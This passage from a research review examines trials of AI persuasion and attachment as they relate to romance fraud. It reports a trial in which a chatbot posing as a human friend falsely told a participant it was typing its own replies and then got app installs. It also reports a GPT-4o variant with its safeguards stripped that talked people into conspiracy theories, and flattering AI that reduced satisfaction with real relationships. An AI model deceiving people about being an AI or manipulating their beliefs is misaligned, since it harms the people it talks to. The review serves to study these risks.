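That is about twice what the earlier experiment found. Uncertainty about the ten-month figure doesn't explain the gap. Even if the true remaining effect were 0.4 points, the bottom of its interval, the same calculation would give 71% remaining after one month. With the original estimate, it would give 68% if everyone had returned after five months instead of ten. At the earlier experiment's rate, with 42% of the effect remaining after each month, an effect of 12.9 points would fall to 0.002 points after ten months, which no survey could detect.

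An effect that fades quickly at first and slowly later would fit both results. If 40% of the effect is left after a month and 15% after ten months, its half-life is about three weeks in the first month and about six months after that.

| Time since the conversation | Constant half-life of 3.6 months | Fast fall, then slow tail |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 12.9 points | 12.9 points |
| 1 month | 10.7 | 5.2 |
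| 4 months | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| 10 months | 1.9 | 1.9 |

At least two things could produce such a curve. Part of each person's change of mind might last only while the arguments are fresh, and the rest might last longer. Or most people might lose the whole effect within weeks while a few keep nearly all of it. The average would look the same in both cases, but the second would be closer to the pattern among chronic fraud victims.

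The other possibility is that the two studies simply differ. The ten-month study used newer models, always told them to argue with information, and covered ten proposals that debaters had picked as easy to argue for. The earlier study tried eight persuasion strategies on hundreds of issues. The newer study might not have found the same 36% to 42% after a month. Nobody has yet measured the same people after both one month and ten months.

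Two other trials partly support the idea that the effect drops early but doesn't disappear. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a test of how spoken conversations with AI affected the party preferences of more than 3,800 Americans. One week later the effect was only 0.8%. The card gives the immediate effect only as 65% of that of a conversation with a human, so retention can't be calculated. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), 3,412 people answered again five weeks after an AI or a human had argued for more generous treatment of immigrants. Both effects were still detectable, with no clear difference between them.

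### Corrections of false beliefs

Trials in which an AI argues against a false belief have found much less fading. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, or about eight minutes, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. In the first of two studies, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group.

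The researchers recontacted participants in that study after ten days and again after two months. Average belief had barely moved since the conversation, and a rebound of more than about 2.3 points was unlikely. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would be 12.7 points.

These exact figures may have changed. *Science* published an expression of concern about the article because the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers say a reanalysis supports their findings, Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data, with 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second.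 The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, and the summary is unchanged, with belief falling by about 20% and the effect remaining after two months.

An AI tutoring trial shows why a control group is still needed months later. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 people who believed at least one popular myth about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. One group discussed its strongest misconception with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another read a textbook-style passage about it, and a control group chatted with the AI about something else. The figures below are calculated from the average ratings of people who answered every time.

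| Fall in belief since the start | Immediately | After 10 days | After 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 38.9 points | 40.9 | 34.1 |
| Neutral chat | 3.7 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Effect of the tutor (difference) | 35.1 | 29.4 | 20.3 |
| Retention | | 84% | 58% |

The tutored people, considered apart from the control group, seem to have kept 88% of their improvement. But the control group also came to doubt the myths, although nobody had corrected their beliefs. The effect shrank by 15 points, 10 because the control group's belief fell and only 5 because the tutored group's belief rose again.

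Some of the control group may have looked up the answer. Part of the drop is probably also regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme score to be followed by a more ordinary one. The researchers picked each person's highest rating out of 16, which is often a little higher than the person's usual view. A trial that followed only the treated group would miss this and overstate how much of the persuasion lasted.

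The textbook passage had a smaller immediate effect of 26.8 points, and 47% of that effect remained after two months. By then the tutor's advantage over the textbook was no longer statistically significant.

Since many victims fall for new frauds, it also matters whether a correction carries over to new claims. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. Days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, an AI argued against the conspiracy theories participants held about the event. Belief fell by about seven points compared with a neutral chat.

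The researchers then waited for another event. After the second attempt on Trump's life, two months after the first, people who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth about it would stay hidden. The result after Kirk's death was weaker. When 872 participants answered questions about a later mass shooting at a Michigan church, the AI group's conspiracy beliefs were only half a point lower, a difference well within chance. The group did score about three points lower on general conspiracy beliefs. The effect may carry over to new claims, but this evidence for it is thin.

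### An AI that spreads a conspiracy theory

Fraudsters create false beliefs, so the closer comparison is an AI that does the same. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first study, 1,092 of them talked to a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed. It argued either for or against the theory. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The study had no neutral group, so these are changes from participants' starting ratings, but earlier similar studies had found almost no change after a neutral chat.

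Participants who had heard the case for the theory then learned that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Their belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended about six points below where it had started. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief similarly rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4 after the correction. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10%.

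Sherri Tyson kept believing in "Gerald" for far longer, despite objections from her daughter and federal officers. But the participants had held their beliefs for only minutes when the correction came, and they lost nothing by giving them up. The researchers also admitted the deception themselves. In most frauds, the correction comes from someone else, and the offender can still dispute it. Even an admission may not be enough once there is a relationship, as with the romance fraudsters who confessed and kept their victims.

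The trial did not measure participants again later. The correction may have faded, as the fraud lessons did, and the false belief may have returned. Before participants learned that the AI had lied, trust in AI had risen among those who heard the case for the theory, and slightly more than among those who heard the case against it. This rise is a concern because trust in a source can carry over to its next claim.

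### Why some effects last longer

In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) had an AI coach people to recognize that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, self-rated humility on a seven-point scale rose 0.19 points more than in a control group, and the gap was the same two weeks later. The uncertainty interval for the change over those two weeks includes a loss of about half the effect.

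In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about 50 people talked with a chatbot that tried to shift their moral judgements. The effect was slightly larger two weeks later than right after the conversation. People may have kept thinking about what was said, but with so few participants the increase could easily be noise.

| Subject | Trial | Time to follow-up | Retention |
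|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Mahjabin and Baten | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| Moral judgements | *Brief chatbot interactions* | 2 weeks | About 120% |
| British political issues | *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Conspiracy theories | Costello, Pennycook and Rand | 2 months | Close to 100% |
| Psychology myths | Corbett and Tangen | 2 months | 58% |
| British policy proposals | Hackenburg and colleagues | 10 months (median) | 14% |

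Time alone doesn't explain the pattern, because changes in political attitudes had faded more after one month than changes in conspiracy beliefs and psychology myths had after two. The subject may matter. Whether we use only 10% of our brains is a question of fact, and a person who remembers the answer has little reason to reconsider it. Support for a policy also depends on what a person values, and a conversation full of facts may not change those values, so they would remain after the person forgot the facts.

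The information people meet afterwards could produce the same pattern. Someone who stops believing a myth will mostly meet information that agrees with the correction, while someone whom an AI has talked into supporting a policy will keep hearing from its opponents. If this is the main reason, the durable corrections are a poor guide to how long an AI-induced falsehood would last, because in ordinary life people would keep meeting information that contradicts it. Fraudsters limit this by keeping victims away from people who disagree.

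It is harder to assess how prior conviction affects how long persuasion lasts. The conspiracy believers had reasons for their view, and the AI answered those reasons one by one, so there may have been little left to restore the belief. Many people in the policy trials may have had no firm opinion, and a weak opinion is easy to move in either direction. Strong conviction did make conspiracy beliefs harder to shift, with an immediate effect of only about six points among people who called a theory extremely important to their view of the world. That doesn't show whether their change of mind lasted longer or faded sooner than other people's.

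Results also depend on who comes back. If the 31% of people who skipped the ten-month survey had kept none of the effect, retention for the whole group would be about 10% instead of 14%. The bias is worse when the groups drop out at different rates. After two months, Corbett and Tangen had lost 20% of the control group but 11% of the tutored group. In the Kirk experiment, Costello, Rabb and colleagues found signs that whether people returned was related both to their group and to what they believed after the conversation.

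That team also used a "persistence analysis" to test whether people whose belief fell furthest during the session still believed less a month later. This can detect smaller lasting effects than comparing groups can. But it also counts people who changed their minds for their own reasons, and anything that lowered a person's ratings both just after the chat and a month later would look like lasting persuasion. The researchers treat the result as only suggestive.

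### One conversation with a stranger

In nearly all of these trials, people had one short conversation per topic, with a partner they had never met and would not meet again. People in Hackenburg and colleagues' first three experiments had about four conversations each, but usually on a different proposal each time. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations repeated over four weeks, is one of the few exceptions. Many frauds, by contrast, involve months or years of contact.

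The relationship might matter as much as the number of conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people can be unusually persuasive when they message someone who already knows them, and that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to these people. An AI that someone has used and trusted for a year could also be unusually persuasive. In the trial in which AI promoted conspiracy theories, people who trusted AI more at the start were easier to sway in either direction, although frequent users were harder to sway.

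The published averages also don't show what happened to the people most like chronic victims. An average effect of 1.9 points after ten months could mean that everyone was about two points more favourable to a policy, or that 5% of people were 38 points more favourable and the rest had gone back to their old view. People seem to differ this much at the start. In the same conspiracy trial, the estimated gap between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable. Nobody has followed the most persuadable quarter to see whether the effect also lasts longer in them.

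## A week-long trial of trust in AI and human chat partners

Romance-baiting offenders usually message a victim for weeks before they bring up money, so one short chat is a poor test of whether an AI could do their work. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who had worked in scam compounds, the sites where crime syndicates house their workers, many of them trafficked. The researchers also ran a seven-day trial in which volunteers messaged one person and one AI, believing that both were people.

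### Inside the compounds

Between 2022 and 2025 the team interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Most of the insiders (115) were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The team also identified more than 500 suspected compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines.

Gressel and colleagues divide the fraud into three stages:

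1. **Hook.** Workers contact large numbers of strangers, often by pretending to have texted a wrong number, and find out who has money and seems lonely or trusting. They encourage promising targets to move to a private app, a common isolation tactic.
2. **Line.** Workers send the victim friendly or romantic messages every day for weeks or months.
3. **Sinker.** Senior staff take over the account and steer the victim to a fake investment platform. They often allow a few small withdrawals before pressing for larger sums.

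Several people can play the character the victim trusts. Because of the handover, which 127 of the insiders described, the person who asks for the money is often not the one who won that trust.

Workers also drop targets who rarely reply or keep expressing doubts. This may partly explain why victims deep in a fraud seem so hard to convince, since workers have already dropped many of the sceptics.

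The team used insiders' accounts and staffing data to work out who did what in one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. About 87% of the staff, roughly 260 people, worked on the first two stages, which consist almost entirely of text conversations. The paper's summary applies this figure to scam labour in general, but other divisions may be organised differently.

From late 2024 the team asked about AI in more detail. All 34 insiders interviewed in that period said their operations used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, improve the tone of messages and draft replies. Some described small pilots in which AI wrote opening messages or helped one worker talk to several victims at once. None reported an AI running the whole trust-building stage, and insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper. The team found its interviewees through charities, survivor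 networks and existing contacts, so AI use was common in the compounds these people knew but may not have been universal.

### Seven days with two partners

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university and its networks. Four took part in a pilot. Of the other 32, ten dropped out, citing lack of time or interest, which left 22 people from 12 countries. They were told the study was about how people form relationships online.

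Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with both partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The human partners came from the same university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs. The AI partner ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with software that made its texting look human and sometimes restarted conversations that had gone quiet. Both partners followed a week-long plan based on offenders' methods, but kept the relationship platonic.

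At the end, participants rated statements about each partner from 1 to 5. The statements came from three established questionnaires, and the AI scored higher on every measure:

| Measure | What it covers | p-value for the AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep promises | 0.076 |
| Emotional trust | Whether it would be safe to confide in the partner | 0.004 |
| Trust online | Whether the participant felt comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |
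| Connection | Whether the chats left the participant feeling closer or less lonely | 0.020 |
| Overall trust | Average of the scales | 0.007 |

The AI's lead was clearest on warmth and less certain on reliability. None of the statements measured whether participants would believe the partner about money or any other new subject, the kind of trust a fraudster eventually needs.

Because everyone rated both partners, the analysis could compare each person's two scores. This removes differences in how trusting people are in general. A trusting person might give the AI 4.5 and the human 4, and a wary person might give them 2.5 and 2, but both prefer the AI by half a point. The gain in precision depends on how closely people's two scores are correlated:

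People needed in a trial with two separate groups = 2 × people rating both partners ÷ (1 − correlation)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 22 participants would provide as much precision as 88 people who each met only one partner.

The published effect size for overall trust, 0.637, matches the average gap between the two scores divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of similar people would trust the AI more. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 58% to 86%.

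The partners also competed for the same person's attention, and participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. A human partner who would have seemed acceptable alone may have seemed dull beside an AI that was always attentive. The p-value accounts only for chance variation in which participants took part, not in which people the team hired as partners. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and work under threat, so they might do better than these human partners.

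### The request on the last day

On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. About 10 people (46%) complied with the AI's request, and about 4 (18%) with the human's. With so few participants, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human.

Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but report no test of it. A suitable test looks only at people who installed one app and not the other, since the rest favoured neither partner. The published percentages don't reveal how many people that was, but there are only a few possibilities:

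| Installed both apps | Only the AI's | Only the human's | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The result passes the usual 0.05 threshold only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the AI. The requests also differed, since the human suggested a puzzle app and the AI suggested a productivity app that its character claimed to have helped improve. Some participants may have preferred the productivity app, or installed it as a favour.

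Even a precise compliance rate would be a poor guide to how many people would send their savings. As with lottery fees, the decision depends on the break-even chance, which can be much higher for an investment. If someone values pleasing a friend at £2 and avoiding the annoyance of a bad app at £2, they need to be only 50% sure that the request is honest before installing the app. To invest £50,000 for a promised profit of £10,000, they need to be 83% sure (50,000 ÷ 60,000). Participants also knew that they were in a university study, and the apps came from official stores.

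The trial is more relevant to the second stage of the fraud, in which workers only need to win enough trust for a manager to take over. But participants had agreed to a week of contact, so the researchers couldn't tell who would have stopped replying to a stranger.

### After the truth came out

A debriefing message then told participants that one partner had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mostly to hindsight, because nearly everyone who had doubts during the week had decided the partner was human. One participant had asked the AI partner whether it was using AI to write its replies, and believed its answer that it was typing between work projects.

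People may also notice signs that they are talking to an AI without letting those signs affect their trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people who had just chatted with an unidentified adviser whether it was an AI. Of those who had talked to an AI, 94% said yes, but so did 53% of those who had talked to a human. The AI advisers were still more persuasive than the human ones.

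The debriefing could also have tested whether correcting a false belief reduces trust, but the team didn't repeat the trust questionnaires afterward. One participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." That person had accepted the correction, but may still have felt attached to the partner. Some romance fraud victims are in the same position when they return to an offender who has confessed.

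### Whether repeated conversations compound

Gressel and colleagues measured trust in the partners only at the end, so their trial can't show whether it grew during the week. Repeated persuasion could add up, level off or provoke resistance. Fading alone can produce the first two patterns, because some of the earlier effect is still there when the next conversation takes place:

Total effect = effect of this conversation + (share remaining × previous total)

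If every conversation adds 10 points, the totals are:

| Conversations so far | 80% remains until the next one | 40% remains | 14% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 14 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 29.5 | 16.2 | 11.6 |
| Upper limit | 50 | 16.7 | 11.6 |

The last column uses the share that remained after a median of ten months in Hackenburg and colleagues' trial. A persuader who returns every few days can keep a belief much stronger than one who returns the next year, even if the person being persuaded never becomes easier to persuade. Compounding in the stronger sense would mean that later conversations work better than earlier ones, perhaps because trust has grown.

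Jones and colleagues looked for this in four experiments. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them, one at a time, with the same adviser, who argued for an assigned answer. The adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

People became resistant mainly when they could see that the adviser had been wrong. In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. An AI that had been wrong four times persuaded people in 61% of final conversations, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. In the second experiment, participants weren't told the correct answers, and the AI that had been wrong persuaded people in 89% of final conversations, compared with 90% for the one that had been right. That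 AI's success rate didn't clearly rise or fall as the conversations went on.

Trust had little room to grow because it was high from the start. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with them. After four correct answers, the figure was 90%, a rise that could be due to chance. A fairer comparison, which matched how often the AI was arguing for the truth, showed a rise from 74% to 90%. But the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and the evidence for the rise is modest (p = 0.041).

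A good record may matter more when someone has confirmed it. In the third experiment, participants initially answered the final question correctly, with about 95% confidence. An AI that had given four correct answers then talked 67% of participants out of the right answer if they had seen its record confirmed, and 38% if they had not. Romance-baiting offenders supply false confirmation by inventing profits and paying out small withdrawals. None of these experiments tested false feedback, and all five conversations took place in one session, each on a different question.

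In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) spread persuasion about the same subject over roughly two months. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainability with one of four speaking avatars or a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. Immediately afterwards, all four avatar groups picked more low-packaging products in a simulated shopping task with four choices than the group that had no conversation. The text chatbot had no detectable effect.

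Participants could repeat the conversation in a middle session, and 287 returned for a final session. Before the final conversation, only the group assigned to an animated beluga whale chose more low-packaging products than the control group by a margin larger than chance would explain (0.66 products). That lead could have come from the first conversation or the second, but a software fault left too few usable records from the middle session to tell. The final conversation had no detectable further effect in any group, but half of the whale group had already been choosing all four low-packaging products and couldn't improve. The effect may therefore appear to level off only because the task was too easy.

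*Talk2AI* had more participants and more regular contact. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults talked with an AI once a week for four weeks about climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation. Each person kept the same topic and AI model throughout, and knew that they were talking to an AI. After every session, they rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how convinced they still were by their original arguments.

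The published paper describes the data but doesn't report whether opinion change grew or shrank over the four weeks. The ratings would also be hard to add up, because someone who reports a change of 20 points every week may have moved steadily in one direction, gone back and forth, or described the same change four times. The study had no group without AI conversations, and only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data. The researchers measured trust in AI before each session, so the data could be used to check whether trust rose among the people who stayed.

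*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that within a single long conversation, participants changed their stance less often as the exchange continued, and from the 21st turn most kept the same stance. They may have run out of new arguments to consider or become more resistant.

Repeated contact with AI may change whom people consult more than it changes any one opinion. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that after three weeks with AI that flattered and agreed with them, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Other long trials, such as *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which included four weeks of weekday chats, mainly concern attachment to chatbots presented as AI.

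None of these studies randomly assigned people to hear arguments for the same false claim either once or repeatedly and then measured their beliefs months later. They also didn't follow people who had lost money by trusting the AI, so they can't show whether a loss would end that trust or lead to another payment, as it does with some fraud victims.

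## Month-long trials of attachment to and reliance on chatbots

In romance fraud, attachment, reliance, long hours of contact, and harm usually occur together, because the offender builds up the first three to take the victim's money. A chatbot user can experience one of them without the others.

| | Meaning | Possible measure | What to keep in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | Spending a lot of time with the chatbot | Minutes per day in the software's logs | The person may be using it for work |
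| Attachment | An emotional bond with it | Sadness when conversations end | People also miss colleagues and neighbours |
| Reliance | Turning to it for advice, comfort or help with tasks | How often the person acts on its advice | The advice may be good |
| Harm | Being worse off because of it | Loneliness or unaided judgement, compared with a control group | Lonely people may use chatbots more in the first place |

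Several trials lasting three or four weeks have measured some of these, mostly by asking people how they felt.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned people to discuss anything they liked, a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for) or a daily impersonal one (such as how history shaped modern technology). The team measured the outcomes with four questionnaires.

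| Measure | Scale | Average at first measurement | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 | Feeling lonely or isolated |
| Socialising | 0 to 5 | 3.23 | More contact with family and friends |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | 1.45 | Needing the chatbot and feeling distress without it |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | 1.20 | Excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences |

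The trial first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so it would have missed any rise during that week.

By the end of the month, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used the chatbot, so both changes may have had another cause, such as a holiday or a change of season.

The differences between groups are hard to interpret. Both voice groups scored lower than the text group on loneliness, dependence and problematic use. People with personal prompts were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subjects, but less dependent. All these differences were small, and they come from a model that adjusted for how long each person chatted per day. The assignment itself affected that time, which averaged 4.4 minutes for text and 6.2 for the expressive voice. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares text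 users who are keener than most with roughly average users of the expressive voice. If keen people are more prone to dependence, text will look worse after the adjustment even if the voice makes no difference.

The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign how much time people spent. Adjusting for people's first scores accounts for those who were already lonely, but not for someone who lost a partner in the second week and then both felt lonelier and chatted more. People averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

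### Whom people would turn to next

Before and after the month, the same participants also said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, a human or both. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyses their answers.

| Assigned subject | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
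| Own choice | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

This analysis did not adjust for time spent, so it is closer to a randomized comparison. It suggests that confiding in a chatbot makes people more willing to do so again. However, the groups differed at the start. With about 327 people in each, random assignment would produce a gap as large as the one between 20.2% and 31.6% in fewer than 1 in 100 trials. Dropout may explain this gap, since only 981 of the 1,911 people who completed the first survey are in the analysis. If people who disliked confiding in an AI tended to quit when they received personal prompts, the group in the first row was more willing than the group in the third.

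Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, in which 944 people spent five minutes describing a recent emotional experience to an AI or a human stranger. The researchers assigned partners at random, regardless of which kind participants had asked for. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

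Most of this gap, which looks like state dependence, came from people who became more willing to talk to a stranger after trying it. The published counts show that 67.7% of the AI group had asked for an AI beforehand, and the conversation raised that share by only about two points. In the human group, the share fell by almost 17 points from 62.2%.

### Liking a chatbot and wanting more of it

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports two British trials that varied how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. The researchers did this with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity while it processed text. Adding it produced more humour, claims of feelings and interest in the user, while subtracting it made the replies cold and formal.

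The researchers set the vector to one of five strengths, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (warmest). In the main trial, 2,028 adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed emotional matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

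How engaging people found the chatbot, how attached they became and how much they wanted AI companionship in future were all highest at +0.5 and lower at +1. The researchers could detect this peak because they tested five doses, not just the coldest and warmest versions. The typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, according to their automated scoring.

They also separated liking from wanting. Liking is how pleasant a person finds something, and wanting is the urge to have more of it. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. After each conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Each week they also rated, from 0 to 100, how sad they were that the week's conversations were over.

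In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions, and that gap grew slightly over the month.

The pattern resembles the early stages of dependence, but the evidence for wanting is fairly weak. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, and being sorry that something is ending is not the same as craving it. The researchers also sorted individuals by whether their liking and sadness had risen or fallen, and 23% showed falling liking with rising sadness. That figure means little by itself, since sorting people by two coin tosses would put 25% in each of the four groups. The comparison between doses is more useful:

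People exposed per extra case = 1 ÷ (share of cases with warm versions − share with cold versions)

The researchers estimated one extra case for every 23 people who talked to a warm version, a difference of about 4 percentage points. When warm versions were combined with emotional topics, they estimated one extra case for every 11 people, or about 9 points. A "case" here means only a change in a particular direction, however slight, and not a diagnosis.

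At the end of the month-long trial, participants could finish or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a single-session trial, though participants were not randomly assigned to the two trials. Overall, participants did not say goodbye more often to warm versions of the chatbot than to cold ones.

Despite the attachment, people who had talked to warm versions for a month had the same emotional health, on average, as those who had talked to cold ones. The estimated difference was zero, with an interval of 0.05 standard deviations either side. People who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Everyone in both comparisons used a chatbot, so neither measures the effect of having a chatbot compared with not having one.

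A single-session test might have missed some of the changes. After a month, warm versions of the chatbot had raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points more than cold ones. In the single-session trial the difference was 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Repeated conversations may have strengthened the effect. But the month-long group answered on its last day, while the single-session group answered about a month after its only conversation, so the gap between the trials may partly be due to the single session's effect fading before it was measured.

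Participants also discussed moral dilemmas and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Those results are the most relevant to fraud because they could show whether people attached to a chatbot are easier to persuade, but the researchers are leaving them for a separate paper.

Other harms may be too specific for a general wellbeing scale to detect. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people who used flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used neutral AI, though they spent just as much time with others. The effect of flattery on the trial's main outcomes, including the preference for AI advice, was not clearly larger among people with weak social ties or more trust in AI. This is weak evidence against the idea that the effects are concentrated in a small vulnerable group, though a few extreme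 cases could easily go unnoticed in a trial of 1,364 people.

### Taking the AI away

A removal test measures people's beliefs, skills or wellbeing after they lose access to a chatbot. Questionnaires given while they still have access can't measure how they would manage without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, ran a short removal test in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed the same items with an AI that argued for the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

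| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the AI, compared with just before | +21.3 points |
| Alone at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (95% interval −15.3 to +1.7) |
| Alone on new items after using the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |

The unaided scores show that four weeks of correct answers and explanations did not make people better at spotting fakes. A study that measured only assisted accuracy would have missed this and found a clear success.

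It is much less certain that the AI made them worse. The 15-point fall appeared only right after people had used the AI, when they may have been tired or still expecting help. At the start of a session, after two weeks away, the fall was smaller and could have been due to chance. Rani and colleagues also had no control group doing the same tasks without AI. If people who never used the AI had also dropped 10 points, perhaps because the task became boring, the AI would account for only about 5 of the 15 points. The sample had also shrunk from 105 people to 67.

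Participants' written comments are also inconclusive. Rani and colleagues used them to class 21% of participants as having become dependent and 12% as having grown more sceptical of the AI, but illustrated both groups with the same comments from one participant.

In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025), participants did eight sessions of puzzles, reading and brainstorming over four weeks, some with ChatGPT and others without, then took standard intelligence subtests alone. The study found no cognitive change. But eight sessions are few, and a general ability test could miss the loss of a narrower skill, such as checking a source.

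*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took AI away from people who already used it, whereas the two studies above gave people an AI for a particular task. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who spent at least 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

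During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. People in the 14-day group also met others in person more often, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Working time did not change detectably. General mood did not either, so there was no sign that the average person suffered from losing the AI.

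Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Dividing this by the first figure would give retention of about 160%, but the two estimates come from different statistical models and partly different people, so it is safer to say that the effect had not disappeared. People in the 14-day group also said they were still using AI less, although the logs some of them shared showed no clear difference.

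Dropout weakens these results. The last survey in the ban trial reached 86% of the 14-day group but only 74% of the one-day group. If the one-day participants who left were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit of the longer ban would look too large. Reweighting the data to allow for dropout gave similar estimates, but reweighting can correct only for characteristics the researchers had recorded. Participants also knew what they had given up and may have expected to feel more sociable.

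The trial probably left out the most dependent users too, because it accepted only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. Someone who would refuse that offer is closer to a chronic fraud victim than someone who takes it. Even among those who finished, about one in five of the 14-day group used AI during the ban.

### When a company withdraws the model

Companies sometimes withdraw an AI from all its users, including people who would never volunteer to give it up. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. After protests it temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, then announced that outside software would lose access to the model in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

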